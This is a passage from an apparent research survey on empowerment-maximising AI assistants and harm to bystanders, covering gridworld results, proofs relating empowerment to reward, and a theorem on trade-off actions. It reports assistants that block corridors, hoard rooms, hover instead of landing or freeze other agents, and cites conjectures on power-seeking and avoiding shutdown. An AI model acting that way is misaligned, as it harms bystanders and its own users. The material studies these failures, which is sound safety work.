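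Another way to test the explanation is to look at assistants with less control over their surroundings. Du and colleagues and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* both studied assistants that could move blocks. The agents that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained to increase someone else's choices mostly just moved around. None of them could push a wall or a box, and the closest they came was holding a door open by standing on a switch.

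If control causes the loss, these weaker agents should do less harm to third parties. The experiments cannot confirm this, because Franzmeyer and colleagues never measured a neutral third party's options. In one experiment, three trained agents protected a "leader" in a game of tag by getting in the pursuers' way. The pursuers lost opportunities, but they were opponents trying to catch the leader, and the researchers recorded how often they succeeded.

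Another of their experiments had two consumers and a limited supply, but the agent served both. Each round, it received one unit each of resources X, Y and Z to distribute between them. The first consumer tried to use X or Y with equal probability, and the second tried to use Y or Z. Neither could store more than one unit of the same resource. When the agent distributed the units at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts failed because they lacked the resource. Training the agent to increase both consumers' choices, using the best-known version of their measure, reduced this to about 8%.

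A small change turns this game into a test of the control hypothesis. Suppose the agent serves only the first consumer and gives it X and Y whenever it runs out. The first consumer then never fails. In half of the rounds, it still has a unit of Y from before, so it doesn't need the new one. If the agent throws the spare units away and gives Z to the second consumer, the second consumer fails whenever it wants Y, which is half the time. If the agent passes the spare units on to the second consumer, that consumer's failure rate falls to one in six in the long run, and the first consumer still never fails.

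The agent has the same control over Y in both cases. Its control makes the harm possible, but the harm happens only if the agent throws away something the other consumer could have used. The average failure rate with sharing is 8.3%, close to the rate the agent in the original experiment achieved when trained to serve both. Since there is nearly enough Y for both, most of the second consumer's loss would come from the agent's indifference.

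Franzmeyer and colleagues also found that an agent can block a bottleneck with its own body. In one layout, the leader's goal was at the end of a hallway that the leader could enter without help. When the agent looked only one step ahead but gave a lot of weight to later rewards, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. The hallway offered few places to go, so by the agent's measure the leader had more choice outside it. When the agent looked 12 steps ahead, with the same weight on later rewards, it moved to a distant cell and left the way clear. The two cases differed only in how the agent calculated the leader's choices, not in the layout or the agent's abilities.

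## The view that the objective causes the loss: empowerment and reward

The agent in Franzmeyer and colleagues' hallway experiment either blocked its leader or kept out of the way, depending on how it calculated the leader's choices. This suggests that what a designer tells an assistant to maximise can cause a loss. More options usually help people get what they want, but people want particular things, such as a meeting on Tuesday, and need only enough options to get them. An assistant that maximises a user's options can keep adding more long after the user has enough, possibly at a bystander's expense.

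### When more options mean more reward

Nearly all the research on this mismatch concerns the user. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a proof that effective empowerment and reward are connected, which Myers and colleagues believe is the first of its kind:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J \qquad\text{or, rearranged,}\qquad J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

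Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the user's effective empowerment, $J$ is the user's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks better actions over worse ones. An assistant that raises the user's effective empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on the user's average reward.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The user is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward the user can expect from it.
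- The user's tastes are random. Each possible reward function divides a fixed amount of value among the states of the world, and every division is equally likely.
- Every state is reachable from the start.
- The horizon is very long, with $\gamma$ close to 1.

Over a long enough horizon, where a person ends up depends on their reward function and hardly at all on any single action. Their actions therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than they carry about the reward function. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions carry much information about their reward function only if their choice of action substantially affects their reward. A person can therefore have high empowerment only when reward is available to them.

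The result guarantees only a minimum reward, averaged over every possible set of tastes, so it is much weaker than "more empowerment means more reward". A manager with particular tastes can lose as long as hypothetical managers with other tastes gain enough. The minimum is also lower for more competent users. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1, the guaranteed average reward is 0.27 when $\beta$ is 10 and 0.027 when $\beta$ is 100.

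Irreversible choices are a further problem because the proof assumes that the distant future looks the same wherever a person starts. Myers and colleagues themselves give the example of a family deciding to have a child. A child would leave the family with fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

### The copilot that would not land

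Du and colleagues ran into an irreversible choice in their spacecraft-landing game. They trained the software copilot on a score with two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}}$$

The first part rewards a successful landing at the right site, although the copilot cannot see where that site is. The second part is the stand-in for the player's empowerment, and the designer sets its weight, $c$.

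The researchers tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the empowerment term with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. At that weight, the term mainly made the craft steadier. A simulated pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 31% of games, compared with 9% when the copilot's score didn't include the term. A pilot that kept repeating its previous action did about as well with the term as without it. Comments from the human players suggest that they gained stability but lost some control over the left and right thrusters, though most of them could work with that.

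A simple calculation shows why the copilot hovered when the weight was too high. Landing pays once, whereas empowerment pays at every step until the game ends. If we ignore the time limit, hovering forever is worth $c\,\mathcal{E}/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds a landing bonus of $L$ whenever

$$c > \frac{L(1-\gamma)}{\mathcal{E}}$$

Suppose the bonus is 100, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the player's empowerment in the air is 2. The threshold is then 0.5, so a copilot with a weight of 0.4 lands and one with a weight of 0.6 never does. The game, the player and the copilot's abilities are the same in both cases.

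This is good evidence that the objective alone can turn a helpful assistant into an obstructive one. However, the assistant obstructed its own user, and the game had no bystander. The method also still requires the designer to know something about the user's goal, since choosing a sensible weight required knowing that players want to land.

### A dispute over whether empowerment is a safe target

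Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* is much more optimistic. Money, health and knowledge are useful for almost any long-term goal, so people with very different final goals want many of the same things along the way. Cannell concludes that a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Cannell adds that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so a designer who builds in today's values in detail risks locking in a mistake.

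Stephen Zhao objected in the discussion below the essay that people often want fewer options. Tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree have committed themselves to something and accepted the consequences. Zhao cited the hovering copilot as experimental support and concluded that empowerment is not safe to maximise.

Cannell replied that the copilot hovered because the game is so short. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot could live for years after touching down, landing safely would be the best way to keep the pilot's options open. He accepted that an assistant maximising only empowerment would always put long-term power ahead of a nice meal, and said this was why the title has "almost" in it. He proposed using empowerment for the long-term part of what people value and modelling the short-term part separately, which he expects to be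 much easier. Zhao answered that nobody has a good way to decide where the long term begins, and that an assistant would be short-sighted if the cut-off were too short but would never let the person spend any money if it were too long.

Cannell is probably right about the lander, and a longer horizon also fixed the hallway-blocking in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiment. But the argument from shared goals is about people who gather power in order to use it, and who at some point spend the money or take the job. An assistant that maximises power for its own sake never reaches that point, and lengthening its horizon only postpones the problem.

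The essay offers even less support for an assistant with a single user. When Cannell considers how well AI systems would cooperate, he contrasts systems designed to empower humanity broadly with "selfish" ones, including those designed to empower specific people.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of goals. Their alternative, *goal-attainment power*, starts from a list of goals the person might have. For each goal $g$, the person's capability $C(s,g)$ is the probability that they would reach it from state $s$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power combines these capabilities:

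$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. At that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with four goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever one they pursue has 0 bits. The second person would need eight such goals to have 1 bit.

The assistant doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need the list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, which allows for human limitations. For example, a door with a code that the person could never work out adds to their empowerment, because some sequence of key presses opens it, but it doesn't add to their goal-attainment power.

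### How goals and empowerment are connected

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how the two measures are related. In their model, a robot helps one human, who pursues one of $N$ equally likely goals for a fixed number of steps. There is no bystander. They prove a chain of inequalities:

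$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

From right to left, the four quantities are:

- *Empowerment*, $\mathfrak{E}$, in a version that covers the person's whole path through the states and lets them react along the way.
- *Directed information*, $I(A\to\xi)$, which is how much the person's actual actions $A$ influence the path $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi).
- *Goal revelation*, $I(G;\xi)$, which is how much an observer learns about the person's goal $G$ by watching the path.
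- A floor, $B$, which the researchers calculate from goal-attainment power.

Directed information adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already revealed:

$$I(A\to\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Ordinary mutual information would be unsuitable here because people react to what they see, and this measure would count the world's influence on their actions as their influence on the world.

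The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through actions. Any directed information beyond goal revelation comes from randomness in the person's behaviour, such as exploring or fidgeting.

The first inequality takes a little more work. Suppose an observer always guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up with. If no path satisfies two goals at once, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Let $q = 2^{I}/N$, which is never higher than the person's average success rate. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, then gives

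$$B = \log_2 N - h(1-q) - (1-q)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. When $q$ is no better than chance, $B$ is zero. With two goals, a 90% chance of reaching either, and $\zeta$ set to 1 for simplicity, the floor is 0.53 bits. As the success rate approaches 100%, the floor approaches the full $\log_2 N$ bits.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the derivations under the direction of one of the researchers. But the proofs are short, and the examples are easy to check by hand.

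### Why the chain does not work in reverse

A person who can reach their goals must have at least some empowerment, but a person with empowerment may still be unable to reach their goals. This second point is the important one for assistance. For example, a room with one door could have either of two control panels. The first offers 16 light settings but leaves the door locked. The second can only open the door or leave it shut. In one step, the first panel gives the person $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of empowerment and the second gives them 1 bit. If the person might want either to leave or to stay, the first panel lets them attain only one of these goals, which is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of power, and the second lets them attain both, which is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the first panel, even though the person could not leave.

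Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has three steps to enter one of four rooms. One assistant disables the doors and gives the person a board of seven switches, so each step has eight possible results and there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant disables the switches and lets the person enter any room at any of the three steps, or never, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. Maximising empowerment therefore favours the first assistant's choice, even though it prevents the person from entering any room.

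Effective empowerment depends on which actions the designer assumes the person will take. The table compares the maximum with the values calculated when the person presses all 12 buttons at random and when they press the button for the room they want.

| | Switchboard | Working doors |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (the maximum) | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Directed information, random presses | 7.85 bits | 3.35 bits |
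| Directed information, actual pursuit of a goal | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Rooms the person can reach | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Measuring what people actually do gives the right answer in this example, as Myers and colleagues intended when they dropped the maximum. The program for Disempower-Grid assumes random actions instead, which gives the wrong answer. It records only where the agent ends up, so light switches could not distort its results, but it still counts a cell that nobody will ever want to visit the same as the goal cell.

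Directed information can also be high when goal revelation is zero. A person who flips switches at random, regardless of their goal, has a lot of influence on the room, but an observer learns nothing about that goal.

Goal revelation can be high even when the person never succeeds. Suppose two buttons each deliver the right outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fail in the same way. Watching the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If the assistant swaps the wires, each button delivers the other's outcome, and the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits. The swap doesn't change any measure based only on how much information passes between goals and outcomes, because it only relabels the outcomes. A real person would soon learn to press the other button, so this failure is most worrying when people have only one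 attempt or the mix-up is too complicated to learn.

### How often the measures agree

The researchers built the worlds in these examples to make the measures disagree. To see what happens in less contrived worlds, they simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person chose between eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal.

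The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 bits was goal revelation, and the floor averaged 0.274 bits. Empowerment and the floor put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order (Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of environments.

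That last figure is well above chance, since with 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate it by comparing it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In these environments, empowerment is a decent proxy for being able to get what you want.

But the researchers acknowledge that the simulation excludes both of the failures above. Every outcome is something a person might want, so there are no useless light switches, and nobody has swapped the wires. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The $\tau$ between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments are much larger and contain many things that nobody cares about, so we should expect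 the measures to agree less there.

The researchers also propose a way to monitor a deployed assistant from its logs. Let $P$ be the share of interactions in which users get what they were after, and let $K$ be the average number of possible goals that an interaction satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. Then

$$I(G;\xi) \;\ge\; P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

With ten possible goals, an 80% success rate and one goal satisfied per interaction, goal revelation is at least 1.97 bits out of a possible 3.32. The researchers advise against using this number as a training reward, because it becomes unreliable as a measurement once an assistant is rewarded for it. Using it to protect bystanders would be even harder, since an assistant's logs rarely record what other people were trying to do.

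### A bystander's options and a bystander's reward

A bystander's reward can also fall while its empowerment stays the same. Suppose a bystander with four moves has its goal in a dead end to the north, and the assistant puts a box in the cell just north of the bystander. Its one-step empowerment is still 2 bits, because standing still replaces the lost cell as a fourth outcome, but its reward drops to zero until the box moves. If it had been reaching a goal every five steps, it would lose ten points over a 50-step episode.

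A longer horizon captures part of this loss, because the bystander can no longer end up in the cells behind the box. But those cells count the same as any others, even though one of them was the only place the bystander wanted to go.

A bystander's empowerment can also fall while its reward stays the same or rises. Suppose all the bystander's goals appear along one corridor, and the assistant seals off the open floor on either side. The information in three random moves falls from 3.62 to 2.33 bits, but a bystander that was already walking straight from goal to goal scores as many points as before. If the assistant instead carried the bystander to each goal in turn, the bystander's actions would have no effect and its empowerment would be zero, but its reward might be higher than before.

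Myers and colleagues' theorem does not rule out any of these cases, because it only sets a minimum for average reward. When a bystander's effective empowerment falls to zero, so does that minimum, whatever the actual reward. A positive result under Definition 3.1 therefore does not show that a bystander got less of what they wanted. Such a result may still matter, because people change their minds and many would rather not be carried, but this is a different kind of harm from missing a meeting.

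Goal-attainment power is better at detecting the blocked goal. If each of the four neighbouring cells is a possible goal, the box lowers the bystander's power from 2 bits to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58. The measure can do worse in the booking page example, where the colleague gets every room but cannot choose when. If the possible goals are to use each room at some point in the week, the colleague attains all of them and, apart from any discount for delay, loses no power. The measure detects the loss only if the possible goals include more specific ones, such as having a particular room on Tuesday, so its result depends on which goals the evaluator chooses to list.

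### What the view predicts

If the objective causes the loss, changing the objective should change the loss even when the environment and the assistant's abilities stay the same. Suppose the manager needs one meeting room, and the assistant can hold up to three. With one room, the manager can meet or not meet, which is 1 bit of empowerment. With three, the manager can use any one of them or none, which is 2 bits. An assistant trained on the manager's empowerment will therefore hold all three, and the colleague, who could have used either of the other two rooms or neither, will go from 1.58 bits to zero.

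An assistant rewarded for meetings held gets the same score with one room as with three. It has no reason to hold the spare rooms or to release them, so what it does may depend on habits it learned early in training or on whether each booking carries a small penalty. The view therefore predicts that rewarding the assistant for what the user wants will reduce the harm, but not that it will eliminate it.

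The first version of the bystander study could not test this properly, because none of its four objectives used the user's goal and they may all have shared the same flaw. The revised version includes an assistant that knows the goal. Yang and colleagues report that disempowerment rates in this version varied greatly between objectives in the same layouts.

Even a perfect measure of what the user wants leaves out what the bystander wants. If the manager needs all three rooms for meetings at the same time, an assistant rewarded only for meetings held will take them all, and the colleague will be no better off than before.

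## The view that people's options compete in a shared space

According to the third explanation, people who act in the same place affect what each other's actions can achieve, so more control for one can mean less for another, whatever objective the designer gives the assistant. For example, if a manager needs all three rooms, a human secretary would also leave the colleague without one.

The idea predates the research on bystanders. In their 2013 survey, Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the empowerment of agents in a shared environment as "intertwined", and they summarise Philippe Capdepuy's work on the subject. If every agent selfishly maximises its own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the situation. Sometimes one agent can gain only if another loses, as in a zero-sum game, and sometimes all of them end up with high empowerment. Agents can also settle into something like a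 Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani give no rule for predicting which of these will happen, and they note that a formal classification was still missing.

Other agents can also be a source of options. In one simulation by Capdepuy and his colleagues, agents on a grid could sense only how many others lay in each direction. An agent alone on the grid would sense the same thing wherever it went, so it would have no empowerment. An agent in a tight crowd couldn't move. When the researchers evolved agents for high individual empowerment, the agents formed structures that kept them close together but left room to move.

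Competition for the meeting rooms is milder than a zero-sum game. Suppose each room goes to one person for the week, who can use any one of their rooms or none. The first room is worth 1 bit, the second adds 0.58 and the third adds 0.42. If a manager with three rooms gives one to a colleague who has none, the manager loses 0.42 bits and the colleague gains 1. People compete for rooms, but the total number of bits isn't fixed, because an extra option adds less for someone who already has several.

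### Other people's actions as noise

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, model this competition as an *interference channel*, a concept from telecommunications. In such a channel, several senders each transmit to their own receiver, and every receiver also picks up some of the other senders' signals. In the paper's model, an agent's actions are the signal, its own future state is the receiver, and other agents' actions reach that state as noise.

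The total noise that agent $n$ faces is

$$\Sigma^{(n)} = S_z^{(n)} + \sum_{m \neq n} C^{(n)}F^{(n,m)}S^{(m)}F^{(n,m)\top}C^{(n)\top}$$

The first term is ordinary sensor noise. In the second, $S^{(m)}$ describes how widely agent $m$ varies its actions, $F^{(n,m)}$ is how strongly those actions affect agent $n$'s future state, and $C^{(n)}$ picks out the part of that state that agent $n$ senses. Agent $n$'s empowerment compares the spread of outcomes when it acts with the spread from noise alone:

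$$\mathcal{E}^{(n)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big|C^{(n)}F^{(n,n)}S^{(n)}F^{(n,n)\top}C^{(n)\top} + \Sigma^{(n)}\big| - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big|\Sigma^{(n)}\big|$$

The vertical bars denote determinants, which measure the size of a spread in several dimensions. Each agent has a limited budget for varying its actions. To find how the agents would use their budgets, the program computes each agent's best response to the others in turn and repeats this until no agent's choice changes.

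If each agent controls and senses a single number, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Let $P_n$ be agent $n$'s budget, $f_{nm}$ the effect of agent $m$'s action on agent $n$, and $\sigma^2$ the sensor noise. In bits, the formula for two agents is

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{f_{nn}^2P_n}{\sigma^2 + f_{nm}^2P_m}\right)$$

Suppose a user and a bystander each have a budget of 12, sensor noise of 1, and an effect of 1 on their own outcome. If neither affects the other, each has $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 13 = 1.85$ bits of empowerment. If each person's actions also affect the other's outcome half as strongly as their own, the noise for each rises from 1 to $1 + 0.25 \times 12 = 4$, and their empowerment falls to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit. If an assistant quadruples the user's budget to 48, the user's empowerment returns to 1.85 bits and the bystander's falls to 0.47.

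| Situation | User's bits | Bystander's bits |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on each other | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Equal budgets, some interference | 1 | 1 |
| User's budget quadrupled | 1.85 | 0.47 |
| Equal budgets, bystander frozen | 1.85 | 0 |

In the third row, the assistant leaves the bystander able to do everything they could do before. But the user now does more in the same space, so the bystander's actions have less reliable effects.

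This kind of loss depends on the user's actions being unpredictable. A bystander who knew exactly what the user was about to do could allow for it, so the user's actions would no longer count as noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' definition of empowerment has a similar dependence because it averages over the robot's possible actions, which makes the robot part of the channel between a person's actions and their results. A robot that always swaps the wires behind two buttons leaves the person's empowerment intact, but one that tosses a coin each time to decide whether to swap them reduces it from 1 bit to zero.

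In the last row of the table, an assistant has a reason to freeze a bystander, since a bystander who can't move adds no noise. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the freezing in their experiments, but only for assistants that infer the user's goal. They expect an empowerment-trained assistant to have less reason to freeze anyone, because it already assumes in its estimates that the bystander moves at random. The interference model suggests the opposite, since assuming random movement doesn't remove the noise. Yang and colleagues' explanation could still hold in gridworlds where the bystander seldom gets in the user's way.

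### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah and colleagues first tried the model on two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent applies torque at its own hinge and senses only its own angle. An "egoistic" agent assumes the other does nothing and, at each step, takes the action that most increases its own empowerment. It usually tries to swing its pendulum upright, where small differences in torque lead to large differences in angle.

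The researchers varied how much torque each agent could use. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When they were similarly strong, both could get upright together. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had. Neither agent's objective included the other, so a difference in strength can let one agent gain at the other's expense without any hostility.

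However, this result combines two kinds of loss. The stronger agent's actions add noise, and the tendon holds the weaker pendulum in a position where its own torque has less effect, which lowers $F^{(n,n)}$. The second loss is much like the effect of a box in a doorway, and the view that control causes the loss could explain it just as well. Separating the two would require calculating the weaker agent's empowerment with the interference removed and its position unchanged.

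When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some where it couldn't have done so alone. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still succeed. This favours the view that an agent's objective affects whether it uses its strength to dominate or support the other agent.

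The other experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, they lined up and their average empowerment fell steadily, because each agent had less and less control over its own heading. When every agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the agents formed two streams moving in opposite directions. Selfish behaviour therefore kept more options open for the group than conformity did, though some agents could still have lost options without this showing in the average.

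In a variant with 100 agents, 99 of them maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom to choose a heading, while the leader moved against them. The leader's options clearly grew at the expense of the other agents' options, but those agents were all helpers. Both experiments include only agents that give or receive help. A third pendulum tied to the first two would be a simple way to add an agent that does neither.

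Whether options compete also depends on which options the researcher counts. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent maximised the number of different views it could reach. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. Staying together helps an agent that needs neighbours in view, but turning together reduces each agent's control over its own heading.

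### Unrelated goals in a maze

Competition can also appear when researchers measure reward instead of information. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put a simulated human and a powerful AI in a maze with 31 open cells. They measured how useful each situation was to an agent that might have any of many goals, a quantity they call POWER. For the human, it is

$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(s) - R_H(s)\big]$$

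where $R_H(s)$ is the human's immediate reward in state $s$ and $V_H(s)$ is the total discounted reward from that point on. The average is over many randomly drawn pairs of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI. The human learns first, beside an AI that moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policies and train the AI against them, so the human never adapts to the trained AI.

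Although the two agents' rewards were statistically unrelated, situations that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The table gives the correlation between their POWER values across all situations (−1 is perfectly opposed, 0 is unrelated).

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

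The first column is surprising because agents that can share a cell can't block each other. The explanation is that each reward function assigns a separate value to every pair of positions, so the human's reward also depends on where the AI is. Suppose the human has two possible moves and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the AI has only one place to go, the human can pick the better of two known rewards and gets 0.67 on average. If the AI has two places to go and the human can't tell which it will choose, the human can only pick the move with the higher average reward, which gives 0.62. In the maze, the human's POWER likewise fell from 0.680 to 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction instead of in a corridor.

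The human loses because the AI has become harder to predict, which is the interference problem again. It also means the agents' goals were less separate than "independent" suggests. But most managers don't care which chair a colleague sits in, and the user and bystander in Disempower-Grid are rewarded only for reaching their own goals. We should expect weaker competition between such people, at least as long as they don't physically get in each other's way.

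Forbidding the agents from sharing a cell made them less opposed when they had short horizons, since both lost POWER by standing next to each other. With long horizons, the same rule made them more opposed. The AI had its highest POWER when it was well placed to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had very little POWER in those positions. Harris and Suo say that this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, but they did not publish the data for that observation.

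The long-horizon result fits a conjecture by Alexander Turner and other researchers that agents giving nearly full weight to later rewards tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses this conjecture, which extrapolates from results about agents that avoid shutdown because it would end their options. The maze results provide some support for it, but only when the agents could block each other. When they could pass through each other, the far-sighted agents were less opposed than the short-sighted ones.

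A negative correlation shows that the two agents would rank situations differently. It does not measure disempowerment, which under Definition 3.1 is how much the bystander loses when a particular assistant replaces another. Two agents can have strongly opposed preferences and still spend most of their time in situations that suit both.

### Taking options away on purpose

In the experiments so far, one agent's loss is a by-product of another's gain. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built a video-game enemy that reduces a player's empowerment deliberately. Before each move, it scores its options with a weighted sum:

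$$\alpha_A\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{\text{enemy}}] + \alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{\text{player}}] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{\text{transfer}}]$$

The last term, *transfer empowerment*, measures how much the enemy's actions can affect what the player senses, so it favours actions that keep the enemy within reach of the player. The usual weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, and the negative weight on the player's empowerment makes the agent act as an enemy.

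The researchers put the player and an enemy on a platform surrounded by lava. An enemy that could only walk approached the player and got in the way. One that could also push shoved the player into the lava and blocked every route back. When the enemy could heal the player as well, it still pushed them into the lava, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive and never enough to let them get out. A living player gave the enemy something to control, which raised its own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, it let the player die. In another level, it used remote triggers to fire turrets at a player on the far side of a wall.

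The researchers described selected games and did not measure how often each behaviour occurs. Their descriptions are still useful for comparison, because some of the behaviour looks much like what Yang and colleagues saw. Both the game enemy and the push-only assistant stood where somebody else needed to go, but the weight on the other person's empowerment is negative for the enemy and zero for the assistant.

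That difference should show up when circumstances change. If the player moves to an empty part of the level, the enemy has a reason to follow, but an assistant has no reason to follow a bystander unless the bystander's new position affects the user. An enemy that can no longer push looks for another way to do harm, whereas an assistant that has lost its only harmful way of helping may help in some other way. However, a bystander watching a single episode might not be able to tell indifference from hostility.

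### Losses without a blocked passage or a bad objective

The competition view makes a prediction that the other two don't. Suppose the manager's assistant can't book rooms and only tells the manager when one becomes free. Its designer rewards it for meetings the manager wants and holds. The assistant doesn't close a bottleneck or hoard spare rooms, but the manager now gets to free rooms first, so the colleague finds fewer. Removing the assistant's access to the booking page wouldn't help, because it has no access, and a better model of the manager's wishes might make things worse for the colleague.

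Several of Yang and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. If options compete, the user should gain something when the bystander loses options. But the blocked corridor could have stayed open without any loss to the user, and the assistant left the bystander in its corner out of indifference, not because the user needed the space. Disempowerment rates also changed with the objective even when the layouts stayed the same, which a shortage of space alone can't explain.

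Yang and colleagues' experiments also do not test competition in the way that Shah and colleagues' do. Yang and colleagues note that theirs is not an equilibrium analysis, because the bystander never adapts. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the weaker pendulum pursued its own empowerment at every step and still lost. A bystander who pushed back might recover some options, or might add noise for the user and give the assistant a new reason to keep the bystander out of the way.

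A direct test would use open grids without movable boxes, where the assistant can only give the user information. If the bystander still lost empowerment, and lost more in the runs where the user gained more, competition would be the likely cause. The designer would then have to decide how to weigh the user's gain against the bystander's loss, the problem joint empowerment tries to address.

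## What the theorem on trade-off actions proves

None of the three explanations alone accounts for all the results. In the revised version of their study, Yang and colleagues connect the environment with the objective in a theorem about *trade-off actions*, which help the user and hurt the bystander. They prove, roughly, that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it chooses such actions often enough and doesn't make up for the damage in other ways. This is close to common sense, so the theorem's value depends on how precisely they quantify "often enough" and "make up for".

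### The definitions and the theorem

A box pushed today may trap someone only later, so the definitions use long-run totals. Let $Q_B(s,a;\pi_A)$ be the bystander's expected total of discounted empowerment if the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its trained policy $\pi_A$ from then on. $Q_U$ is the same total for the user. Under Definition 4.1, $a$ is a trade-off action if

$$Q_U(s,a;\pi_A) - Q_U(s,a^{\text{ref}};\pi_A) \ge \delta_U$$

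$$Q_B(s,a^{\text{ref}};\pi_A) - Q_B(s,a;\pi_A) \ge \delta_B$$

where $\delta_U$ and $\delta_B$ are both positive and $a^{\text{ref}}$ is the behaviour used for comparison. When the action closes a bottleneck, for example, the comparison is with leaving it open.

Definition 4.2 covers how often the assistant chooses such actions. It uses the *cumulative excess mass*, $\eta$, which is the extra probability that the trained assistant gives to trade-off actions compared with the reference policy, added up over time. One way to write it is

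$$\eta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\pi_A(\mathcal{T}\mid S_t) - \pi_A^{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{T}\mid S_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of trade-off actions available in the current state. Ignoring the discount, an assistant that takes six trade-off actions in an episode has an excess mass of 4 if a random assistant would have taken two in the same situations.

Theorem 4.3 also needs a limit, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$, on how much the bystander gains from everything else the trained assistant does differently. It then states that

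$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_B(\pi_A,\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) > 0$$

Suppose the excess mass is 4, each trade-off action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and the offsetting gains are at most 0.5 bits. The trade-off actions then reduce it by at least 0.8 bits in total, so the bystander has at least 0.3 bits less empowerment than with the reference assistant. If the offsetting gains could be as high as 0.9 bits, the theorem's condition would not hold, but the bystander might still be disempowered, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

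### A short proof that never uses the user's gain

The proof splits the disempowerment into two parts:

$$D_B = L - G$$

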